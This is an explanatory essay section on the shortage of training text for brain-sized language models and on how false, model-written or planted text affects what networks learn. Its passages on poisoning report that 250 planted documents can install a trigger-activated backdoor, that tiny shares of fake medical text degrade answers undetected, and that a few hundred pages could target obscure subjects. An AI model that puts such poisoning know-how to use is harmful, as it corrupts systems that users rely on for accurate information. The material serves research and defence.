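Private text is plentiful, but nobody knows precisely how much there is. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total on closed platforms by dividing the amount of text on each large platform by that platform's share of web traffic. This gives 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook's figures but only 140 trillion using Reddit's, and the average they used was 760 trillion. They put instant messages at over 1,000 trillion tokens and a year's email at perhaps 625 trillion. Adding closed platforms and messages to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate the privacy of billions of people and require combining text owned by competing companies.

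Developers could pay people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, they would need nine years to close the gap for the sparse 10^14-parameter network.

Models can also produce training text by doing tasks, such as writing programs, running them and recording what happens. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the results, so developers can discard failures. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek used such records in a late stage of V4's training but doesn't say how many. Moonshot AI also generated them on a large scale to train Kimi K2 after pretraining. As an indication of how much text models can write, OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, though most of that was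 ordinary conversation.

Compute limits how much training text a network can write for itself. Writing a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so if only one attempt in ten succeeds, the writing takes over three times as much compute as the training. Smaller networks could write the text with less compute, but they would fail more often at hard tasks.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

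A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, and it can block those that ignore the request. Many publishers now refuse AI companies' crawlers. Villalobos and colleagues counted the text Google has indexed and didn't subtract these publishers' sites, which may still allow search engines.

If half the indexed text became unavailable, every multiple in the table would double. That change is smaller than the uncertainty in the stock estimate, which is about a factor of three in each direction. But the lost text could be more valuable than average, because publishers that pay writers and editors have the most reason to refuse access. Developers can still use copies they collected earlier, but those contain nothing about later events.

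### What a developer could do at each size

At 10^14 parameters, several methods could supply the 1,100 trillion tokens that the sparse network needs. A developer might train on the good text five times and get the rest from about a dozen rewritten versions of each page. The dense network needs nearly twice as many tokens. At 10^15 parameters, even the sparse network would need about 190 new versions of every good page, and at 10^16 about 1,900. Machines would have to generate most of the text for networks of those sizes, probably by working on tasks with results that a computer can check.

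A developer could also train a larger network on too little text. The compute-optimal dense network for 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters, and with the corrected Chinchilla constants it would end with a loss 0.023 above the floor. A network of 100 trillion parameters trained on the same text would reach 0.017 but use nearly seven times the compute. Training it on the full 2,000 trillion tokens would lower that only to 0.012. So a shortage of text would not prevent anyone from building a brain-sized network, but the extra parameters would lower the loss by only about half as much as they would with enough text.

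These calculations assume that repeated and rewritten tokens keep their measured value in networks thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest network had 8.7 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues' largest had 8.5 billion total parameters, about 1/12,000 as many as a brain-sized network. If the harm from repetition keeps growing with total parameters, as it did in tests on smaller networks, a brain-sized mixture-of-experts network might gain little from even a second or third pass over the same text.

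## What false and unreliable text does to a network

A developer who needs more text has to look further beyond encyclopaedias and journals, to forums, advertisements and pages that nobody has checked. Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting the next token, so it learns people's mistakes along with everything else they write.

### Fifty documents against five hundred

Pretraining heavily penalises a network for giving the correct answer to a question when most of its training text gives a wrong one. Suppose 50 documents answer a question correctly, 500 give the same wrong answer, and all of them use identical words up to the answer. The network reaches the lowest loss by matching these proportions, with a probability of 50/550, or 9%, for the correct answer and 91% for the wrong one. If the answer is a single token, the average loss on it is then 0.30. A network that gave the correct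 answer a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 4.19, because ten of every eleven documents give the wrong answer.

The answer a user sees depends on how the chatbot's software picks tokens. If it always takes the most likely token, the answer is wrong every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about one answer in eleven is right.

Errors do less harm when they differ. If the 500 documents gave 20 different wrong answers, with 25 documents for each, the correct answer would be the most common one, and software that picks the most likely token would get it right. Misprints and careless slips tend to vary in this way. Misconceptions are more harmful because many people make the same mistake.

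### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested networks on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The questions covered health, law, conspiracy theories and 35 other subjects. The researchers tried the first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Any answer that made no false claim counted as true, even "I have no comment", so they also judged whether each answer was informative.

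A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. For GPT-3, the rates were 20% and 18%. Instructions that encouraged truthfulness raised GPT-3's rate of true answers to 58%, but most of the additional true answers were uninformative, so the rate of answers that were both true and informative rose only to 21%.

Larger networks gave fewer true answers than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The table shows the results for four sizes of GPT-3.

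| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False but informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The smallest network scored best on truth mainly because 23% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2% for the largest. The larger networks gave a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative, but they also replaced harmless empty answers with false ones that a user might believe.

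Imitation of human errors is the most likely explanation for most of the false answers, rather than some other problem with the questions, such as odd phrasing. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger networks did better. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. GPT-Neo/J, a family of networks that the researchers had not used to select questions, showed a similar decline in scores with size.

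### How the result changed

The decline with size did not last. Lin, Hilton and Evans later added results for newer networks, including DeepMind's Gopher, which was trained on more strictly filtered text, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's preferences. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest of these did better than the medium-sized ones, but the improvement was very slow. If InstructGPT's trend continued in a straight line, a network of 10^20 parameters, a million times brain size, would score 48%, compared with 95% for a person. The researchers expected faster progress in practice, and a trend based on three sizes per family is weak evidence either way.

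Anthropic's larger networks scored higher than its smaller ones only after extra training that encouraged honest and helpful answers. Without that training, the larger networks scored lower, as GPT-3's had.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggested why a decline might reverse. They tested versions of Google's PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters on eleven other tasks on which larger networks had done worse. Scores fell and then rose on six of the tasks, and kept falling on four. They guessed that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task, which in TruthfulQA is perhaps completing a popular saying. A small network would be unable to do either task, a medium one would do the misleading one, and a large one could ignore it and answer the real question. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, and on several tasks the largest network still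 did no better than the smallest.

Post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into a chatbot, has probably mattered more than size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits it with making GPT-4 more factual. It made no difference on average on the multiple-choice parts of exams, which suggests that it mostly changes which answers a network gives and adds little knowledge.

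Post-training does not always help, though. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% when researchers trained several networks on human preferences. Most of the fall came from the first step, in which a network learns to imitate example answers. Post-training can make a network more truthful only if the example answers tend to be true and the people judging answers favour true ones.

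By 2025 the best chatbot was probably close to the human score on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, according to an informal online comparison. Larger networks also did better before any post-training, so the 2021 result does not describe current networks.

However, a high score has become harder to interpret. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-choice version fixed part of the problem, but *Judging by the cover* reports that the true answer can still be identified 68.9% of the time from six features of its wording, such as its length and whether it opens with a negation. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so answers that begin with "no" are often right.

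### A small dose of medical misinformation

TruthfulQA covers errors that are already common. In a January 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and others tested how little false text it takes to damage a network's medical answers. They added false medical text written by a model to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and trained networks on the result. In the first versions, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three medical topics, according to TechSpot. The networks produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on other medical topics.

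When the researchers replaced only 0.001% of the training text, over 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this was 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles, and that it increased harmful content by 4.8%. That increase is a better measure of the damage than the 7% figure, because a network trained on clean text also gets some medical answers wrong. NYU Langone, the hospital where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, reports that the standard public tests for medical networks did not detect the change. A developer who relied on those tests could release a damaged network without noticing.

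If the harm depends on the share of false text, a very large training set is hard to corrupt on purpose. A dense brain-sized network would need 2,000 trillion tokens, so an attacker would have to plant 20 billion tokens, or 40 million articles of 500 tokens each, to make up 0.001% of its training set. But the share of ordinary misinformation may not fall as the training set grows, because a developer who collects more of the web also collects more of its errors.

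### Planted documents

In some cases the number of false documents matters much more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 networks with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, so that a network might learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

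One hundred documents did not have this effect, but 250 did in networks of every size. The planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest networks' training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest, because the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In a second experiment, a network of 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

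The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which would be about one token in 5 billion of the training text for a dense brain-sized network. If 250 documents were still enough at that size, one person could write or generate the text needed to plant a hidden habit in the network. This is a long extrapolation, since a brain-sized network would be 7,700 times larger than the largest in the experiments. Training on the same text several times, as a developer short of text would have to, could also strengthen the effect.

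In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the planted documents had no competition, because no clean document contained the trigger phrase followed by ordinary text. A false claim about a familiar subject has to compete with everything else people have written about it, so the result does not mean that 250 documents could change a network's answer to any question. In the example above, 250 more wrong documents would lower the probability of the correct answer from 9% to 6%. If there had been only five documents on the subject, all correct, the same 250 would lower the probability from 100% to 2%.

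Planted text should be most dangerous on obscure subjects, such as a small company, a local official or a rumour that no reliable source has answered. A propaganda campaign could fill the gap in coverage with a few hundred pages. Larger networks may be more vulnerable, because they tend to learn more from each example and so need fewer mentions of a claim to pick it up.

### Text written by models

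Language models now write some of the text on the web, and later networks train on it. Shumailov and others warned in 2024 that networks get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before it, an effect known as model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the original text.

Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a network learns the exact frequency of every word in its training text, then writes a new text of the same length to train the next network. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. Once a word has disappeared, no later network in the chain can learn it. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the number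 of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

By the same reasoning, a correct claim that appears in 50 documents would last about a tenth as long as a misconception that appears in 500. But each round means training a new network, so 50 rounds would take a long time, and chance alone is likely to eliminate only the rarest facts. Real networks lose rare facts faster because they don't reproduce frequencies perfectly. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that the text they generate tends to leave out rare content.

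Collapse also depends on throwing the original text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that it no longer occurred when they kept the original text and added each round of model-written text to it (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*). Adding new human text in every round also prevents it, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. Developers can easily keep original text, because archives such as Common Crawl hold copies of the web from before chatbots became popular, but they depend on newer pages for anything that happened later.

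A training mixture may avoid collapse and still contain too much model-written text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and others in which networks trained on an accumulating mixture did worse than one trained only on the original text.

The size of the problem depends on how much of this text reaches the web. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 46 trillion tokens in 2024. If people had posted all of that output, it would have made up at most a fifth of the year's new text. But several other companies also run popular models, and their combined output has grown since.

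Keeping the original text, the remedy for collapse, does not improve accuracy because it preserves misconceptions along with rare facts. The effect of model-written text on accuracy depends on which answers chatbots give. Suppose they add 1,000 pages to the 550 documents in the example. The share of correct documents rises from 9% to 68% if all the new pages are correct, and falls to 3% if they all repeat the misconception. Text from well-trained chatbots could therefore make the web more accurate on common misconceptions, but where chatbots are wrong, their text would make the error much harder to remove.

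### Whether networks recognise reliable sources

The first example assumed that a network can't distinguish correct documents from wrong ones before it reaches the answer, but real documents contain many clues. A medical journal and a conspiracy website differ in vocabulary, layout and the other claims they make. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that networks use such clues to group sources into truthful and untruthful "personas". A network would then infer from its input which kind of source it is continuing, and answer as that kind of source would.

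They first tested this on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values as input, to predict whether its answer would be true. The probe used only the values from the question, before Alpaca began to answer. The probe's accuracy reached about 70%, better than chance but far from reliable.

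Next they trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% as scored by human judges. Training on false answers lowered these shares to 10% and 7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that the network was learning to use an ability it already had.

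Alpaca may partly have learned to say "no", since that is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of true answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers also had a clear effect on these questions, lowering the share to 31%. The evidence that the training carried over to new questions is therefore stronger for false answers than for true ones.

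To study how a network might learn to track the source of a text, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with the name of its speaker. Some speakers nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. The researchers left some speakers' equations for one symbol out of the training data. When tested on that symbol, the network predicted the true meaning for speakers who had been truthful with the other symbols.

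In a second version, the speakers whose equations covered every symbol were each truthful about different symbols, so they no longer formed a truthful group. The network still saw true equations for every symbol, but it no longer applied a speaker's truthfulness to symbols it hadn't seen that speaker use. It predicted false answers even for the most truthful speaker, because the most similar speaker was wrong about the symbol missing from the truthful speaker's equations. If real networks work the same way, they can learn to favour the truth only if reliable sources share recognisable features.

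In the first version, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's internal values, whoever the speaker was. The network seems to have computed both and then selected one. This would explain how a little post-training can change many answers at once, since it only has to change which answer is selected. But the experiment labelled every speaker by name, whereas a network trained on web pages must infer the source from the text.

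However, a later paper, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), examined networks' internal representations of truth on four sets of questions and statements, including TruthfulQA, and concluded that these representations rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a network may mostly be recognising what true statements usually look like.

### The same example with a sense of source

Suppose 45 of the 50 correct documents come from carefully edited sources, along with 5 of the 500 wrong ones, and the network can tell edited sources from the rest. After text that looks edited, it gives the correct answer a probability of 45/50, or 90%. After other text, it gives 5/500, or 1%. If it gives a probability w that the source is edited, the probability of a correct answer is

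P = 0.90w + 0.01(1 − w)

| Input | Probability that the source is edited (w) | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an unchecked page | 0 | 1% |
| Gives no clue | 9% | 9% |
| No clue, after some post-training | 55% | 50% |
| No clue, after more post-training | 80% | 72% |
| Looks like an edited source | 100% | 90% |

With no clue in the input and no post-training, the network answers no more accurately than one that can't tell sources apart. It still predicts the documents far better, with an average loss on the answer of 0.08 instead of 0.30. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for telling sources apart, but not for preferring the reliable ones. That preference has to come from post-training or from the input, and the correct answer becomes the more likely one once w passes 55%.

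Greater size should help a network detect finer differences between sources, and so lower its loss. In simple cases, a network far smaller than the brain can do this, as the four-layer arithmetic networks did. Size alone doesn't raise w, because a larger network is also better at continuing an unreliable page in an unreliable way.

Learning to tell sources apart also makes a network vulnerable to forgeries. Suppose someone adds 50 wrong documents to the training data, all made to look carefully edited. The probability that the network continues edited text with the correct answer halves, from 90% to 45%, while for a network that can't tell sources apart, the probability of the correct answer only falls from 9% to 8%. NYU Langone's example of such a forgery is a fabricated study on the safety of performing brain surgery without anaesthesia.

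A larger network might be partly protected if it has learned enough medicine to make the forged claim improbable, whatever the source looks like. That would work best for claims that conflict with many others in the training text. A false date for a minor treaty would contradict very little else, so a network of any size would have to rely on the documents that give the date.

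## Filtering, labelling and weighting sources

A developer who knows that part of the web is wrong can remove unreliable text before training, label every document with its source, repeat trusted text more often than the rest, or train on everything and correct the network afterwards. Developers can also combine these methods, as OpenAI did when it filtered GPT-3's web text, repeated Wikipedia several times, and later trained the network further to make InstructGPT. Removal has the most evidence behind it, but most of that evidence is about exam scores, and a network can do better on exams while still repeating misconceptions.

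### How to build a quality filter

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of selecting training text. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and trained networks of the same design on different selections, so that differences in the results would come from the text. Their main score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

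Their recipe starts from raw web pages. One program extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter. This step alone raised the score of a network with 1.4 billion parameters to 24.1, from 20.7 with the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Simple rules then remove spam, and another program removes duplicates.

Li and colleagues next trained a classifier, a small program that learns to sort documents into two groups. They gave it about 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages chosen at random. The good examples were model-written answers to instructions, from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection, and highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The classifier learned which words and pairs of words distinguish the two groups. It then scored every page by its resemblance to the good examples, and the researchers kept the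 top 10%. After all these steps, 3.8 trillion tokens remained, or 1.6% of the original text.

The classifier raised the score of a network with 1.4 billion parameters from 27.5 to 30.2. The team then trained a network of 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly filtered text with some mathematics and code. It scored 64% on the MMLU exam questions, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

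The choice of good examples for training the classifier mattered a great deal. At 6.9 billion parameters, a network scored 41.0 when the classifier had learned from instructions and forum posts, but 35.7 when it had learned from Wikipedia. Of the methods the team tried, PageRank, which ranks pages by the links between them, comes closest to measuring a source's reputation. Selecting pages with it gave a lower score than skipping the selection step (26.1 against 27.5, at 1.4 billion parameters).

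In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 410,000 of these ratings and checked it against the other 50,000. The classifier took 6,000 GPU-hours to score their whole collection of 15 trillion tokens. They released the pages that scored at least 3, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens, as FineWeb-Edu.

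In a test on networks of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, the filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the two approaches by using the DataComp-LM classifier alongside one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated as educational.

Filtering takes little compute even for a very large network. At the same GPU time per token, scoring the 2,000 trillion tokens that a dense brain-sized network needs would take about 800,000 GPU-hours, or half an hour at Colossus 2.

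### Good style and true claims

Neither classifier checks a page's claims against other sources. Reddit votes show which explanations readers liked, and Llama 3's ratings estimate how useful a page is for teaching. A clear, friendly page that gives the wrong reason for the seasons could score well on both.

Quality classifiers can also mark down accurate text because of its style. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the examples of good text in DataComp-LM are mostly questions and answers, not the prose of books or encyclopaedias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples and found that it gave some well-written, informative pages a 0% probability of being high quality. The classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as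 a sign of poor text. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), classifiers of this type favour the text least like the ordinary web, even among the good examples.

The earlier example of 50 correct and 500 wrong documents shows how well a filter would have to separate them. If it keeps a share a of the correct documents and a share b of the wrong ones, then

share correct after filtering = 50a / (50a + 500b)

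The correct documents outnumber the wrong ones only if a is more than ten times b.

| Filter | Correct documents kept | Wrong documents kept | Share correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores truth | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Favours popular explanations, including the misconception | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Slightly favours truth | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Keeps only carefully edited sources | 90% | 1% | 90% |

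A filter that does not select for correctness leaves the proportions of correct and wrong documents unchanged, however much it improves exam scores. The last row assumes, as before, that 45 of the correct documents and 5 of the wrong ones come from edited sources. A developer could build the filter in that row from a list of trusted publishers, but it would leave far less text than either classifier.

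### How strict a filter a brain-sized network can afford

The best filter also depends on how long the network will train. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with networks that learn to match pictures with captions. A popular filter kept the best 10% of a pool of 128 million pairs. When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the network trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the other network had trained on each of its filtered pairs about 35 times.

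Their explanation is that an example loses value each time the network sees it. They describe the value of a group of examples with a number b, which measures how fast the error falls as the network sees more of them. After k passes it becomes

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of passes after which the value has halved. After about four passes, the best tenth of the data was worth less than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. With one way of ranking the pairs, their formula put the best share to keep at 10% for training on up to 100 million pairs, 20% for up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

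These numbers may not apply to text, because the network in this kind of training compares each picture with many captions, so repetition works differently than in a language model. Goyal and colleagues also don't know whether the constants hold for a pool 100 times larger. But the general argument requires only that good text is limited and that repetition reduces its value, and both are true for language models.

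Li and colleagues found that keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, with scores of 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7. However, their network trained on only 138 billion tokens, and the strictest filter left roughly that many, so it hardly had to repeat any data. A brain-sized network would have to repeat much more. The table shows what several filters would leave of the 510 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are on the indexed web.

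| Share of web text kept | Tokens left | Passes for the dense 10^14-parameter network | Passes for the sparse one, at 350 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, as in DataComp-LM | 8 trillion | 250 | 140 |
| 10% | 51 trillion | 39 | 22 |
| 40% | 204 trillion | 10 | 5 |
| 100% | 510 trillion | 4 | 2 |

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula limits the value of 8 trillion tokens to that of about 130 trillion fresh ones, however often the network reads them. The DataComp-LM share is also a little too low for this purpose, because some of the text its recipe removed was duplicated. Still, unless a brain-sized network can learn from little text, its developer will have to accept many pages that the developer of a small network would throw away.

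### Two bits per parameter

If a developer has to keep doubtful text, marking its source may limit the damage. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) provides the clearest evidence. It measured how many facts a network can store and how other text interferes with storing them.

They invented up to 20 million people and wrote biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They chose these details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. With 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, there are about 2 × 10^14 combinations. Learning one person's combination takes log2 of that number, or 47.6 bits.

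They calculated what a network had learned from its loss on the names and details:

bits learned = N × log2(N0 / e^p) + N × log2(S0 / e^q)

N is the number of people, N0 is the number of possible names (160 million), and S0 is the number of possible combinations of details (2 × 10^14). p is the loss on a whole name, and q is the loss on all of a person's details. If the network predicts the details no better than chance, q equals ln(S0) and the second term is zero. If it predicts them perfectly, q is zero and each person adds the full 47.6 bits.

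Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and never more than 2.3. To store that much, they had to see each fact 1,000 times, though the wording could vary. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. They could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people in the data, they could answer questions about the other half.

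Mixture-of-experts networks store facts almost as well per parameter as dense networks, which use every parameter on every token. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, a dense network stored 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture-of-experts network that used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. When each fact appeared 100 times, the dense network stored 1.5 times as much.

At 2 bits per parameter, a network of 10^14 parameters could store 2 × 10^14 bits, or 25 terabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a brain-sized network would have room for more than 14,000 times as much. (The result also bears on the comparison with synapses. If a synapse holds up to 4.7 bits and a parameter 2, a synapse is worth about two parameters, not the 0.3 that follows from two bytes of storage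 per parameter.)

### Useful text among junk

Next, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the network to learn about them. They compared the number of useful facts these networks stored with the number stored by networks trained on each fact 100 times without junk.

| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with no junk |
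|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 1 |
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | 1/20 |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Seven eighths junk | 600 | 2/3 |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |

Without a mark, even ten times as many appearances did not make up for the junk, although training took 80 times as long. The mark was a special token at the start of every useful biography. The network was given no explanation of the token, but it could learn during training that the facts after it came up again and were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting wikipedia.org in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

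The harm depends on the kind of junk. When the junk repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, the network learned the useful facts as well as it had without junk, presumably because it learned the biographies quickly and then had little left to learn from them. On the real web, a million pages with the same joke may therefore do less harm to a network's memory than a million lists of random serial numbers.

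However, none of the junk was false. It described different people and never contradicted the useful biographies, so the experiment shows that a mark keeps useful facts from getting lost, but it doesn't show whether a network will favour a marked source over an unmarked one when they disagree. A common misconception also differs from random junk because it appears on hundreds of pages, so the network is as likely to learn it as any other repeated fact.

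### Labelling every page with its address

Web crawlers record the address of every page, so a developer can label sources without judging them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this by putting the address in front of each document for most of pretraining. Near the end, the researchers removed the addresses so that the network would also work without them. Training was up to 33% faster than with the standard method. After training, adding a suitable address to a prompt improved the network's performance on some tasks and reduced harmful output.

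The researchers don't know why the addresses help, and they trained only one network for each setting. They also left open how the labels interact with post-training, which largely determines what kind of source a chatbot imitates.

Most questions contain no clue about the source, but a web address in the prompt could supply one. An address is also harder to forge than a style. If a forger can't publish on the edited sites, the labels let the network distinguish forgeries from text on those sites, and in the earlier example the probability of the correct answer after a trusted address can stay near 90%. This fails if the forger gets a false claim into the encyclopaedia.

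Labels might also affect how much a network learns from each document. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggests that networks can come to rely more on reliable sources as a side effect of ordinary training. If this happens in pretraining, a label could help a true claim from a reliable site outweigh several false ones from elsewhere. But the network would have to learn which labels mark reliable sources, and it can do that only if the rest of its text tends to agree with those sources. On a subject where most pages share a misconception, it might learn to rely on the wrong sites.

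### Repeating trusted text

Repetition changes the proportions directly. Suppose the network reads the edited documents in the example k times and everything else once. The share of correct readings is then

(45k + 5) / (50k + 500)

It rises from 9% with one reading to 26% with four, and passes 50% at 13. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, 13 readings would be a poor way to lower the loss, but they might be worthwhile if the aim is a true answer.

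Tests of mixing web text with other sources have mainly measured benchmark scores. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. This raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text came from three weaker selections, but lowered the score by 1.2 points when it came from their own filtered selection. A developer with a good filter may therefore have to accept lower benchmark scores to include more text from edited sources.

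The main difficulty for a brain-sized network is the shortage of verified text. Allen-Zhu and Li count 4.5 billion words in English Wikipedia and estimate fewer than 16 billion in textbooks. Together these come to about 27 billion tokens, or 0.001% of what the dense 10^14-parameter network needs. For this text to make up 3% of the training data, as Wikipedia did for GPT-3, it would have to be repeated about 2,200 times. Journals, newspapers and edited books would help, but even if all the high-quality text on the public internet were verified, its 10 trillion tokens would be only 0.5% of what the network needs.

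The trusted sources' total share of training matters less than it seems, because a document's influence depends mainly on its share of the text on the same subject. Including Wikipedia and the textbooks sixteen times would take up only 0.02% of training but could still change the answers to many common questions. It would not help with subjects that no trusted source covers.

### Saving the best text for last

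A developer can also put trusted text at the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is falling and little training remains that might overwrite what the network learns from it. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter network this way, switching for the last 200 billion tokens to a mixture of 70% web text, chosen with a stricter filter, and 30% mathematics. They ran this stage again separately with 270 billion tokens and averaged the parameters of the two resulting networks. The final network did well, but Li and colleagues had made several other improvements too, so its score doesn't show how much the last stage contributed.

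This stage was about a tenth of the whole run. For the dense brain-sized network, a tenth of training would be 200 trillion tokens, enough to go through Wikipedia and the textbooks over 7,000 times. Going through them only once would take about 450 of the run's 33 million steps, at 60 million tokens per step. Nobody has tested whether so short a stage could change much in a network of that size. To make the stage longer, a developer would probably have to fill most of it with text scored highly by a classifier but not checked by anyone.

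### Correcting the network afterwards

People who favour training on everything can cite tests by Joshi and colleagues, in which a little post-training changed many of a network's answers. A network trained on conspiracy websites can also explain what their readers believe, which helps if someone asks it to respond to their claims. A network trained only on encyclopaedias might not recognise those claims.

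Some errors in the training text may also do little harm. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) cites work by Havrilla and Iyer in which networks that learned to write out their reasoning still performed well when a low or moderate share of the examples contained errors. But the survey concludes that factual errors in training text carry over into a network's answers.

Post-training works mainly by making a network answer more like its reliable sources. If no edited source covers the subject, post-training can't improve the answer this way, and somebody has to supply the fact. *More RLHF, More Trust?* found that training on human preferences can also make answers less truthful.

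A developer can use both filtering and later correction. Li and colleagues trained a network on filtered data and then on instructions. The instruction training made it better at conversation, and it kept most of its benchmark performance. Later correction is best justified as a way to fix errors the filter missed, rather than as a replacement for filtering.

### Who does the checking

All of these methods eventually depend on someone deciding what is true or whom to trust, and people can't do this for the whole training text. One full-time reader gets through about 30 million words a year, and checking a claim takes much longer than reading it. Reading Wikipedia and the textbooks would take about 700 person-years, which a company could pay for. Reading the filtered DataComp-LM text would take about 95,000 person-years, and reading the 2,000 trillion tokens for a dense brain-sized network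 would take 50 million.

Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality also had only limited value for identifying text that improves a network. People can judge truth well if they look things up, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at judging training text.

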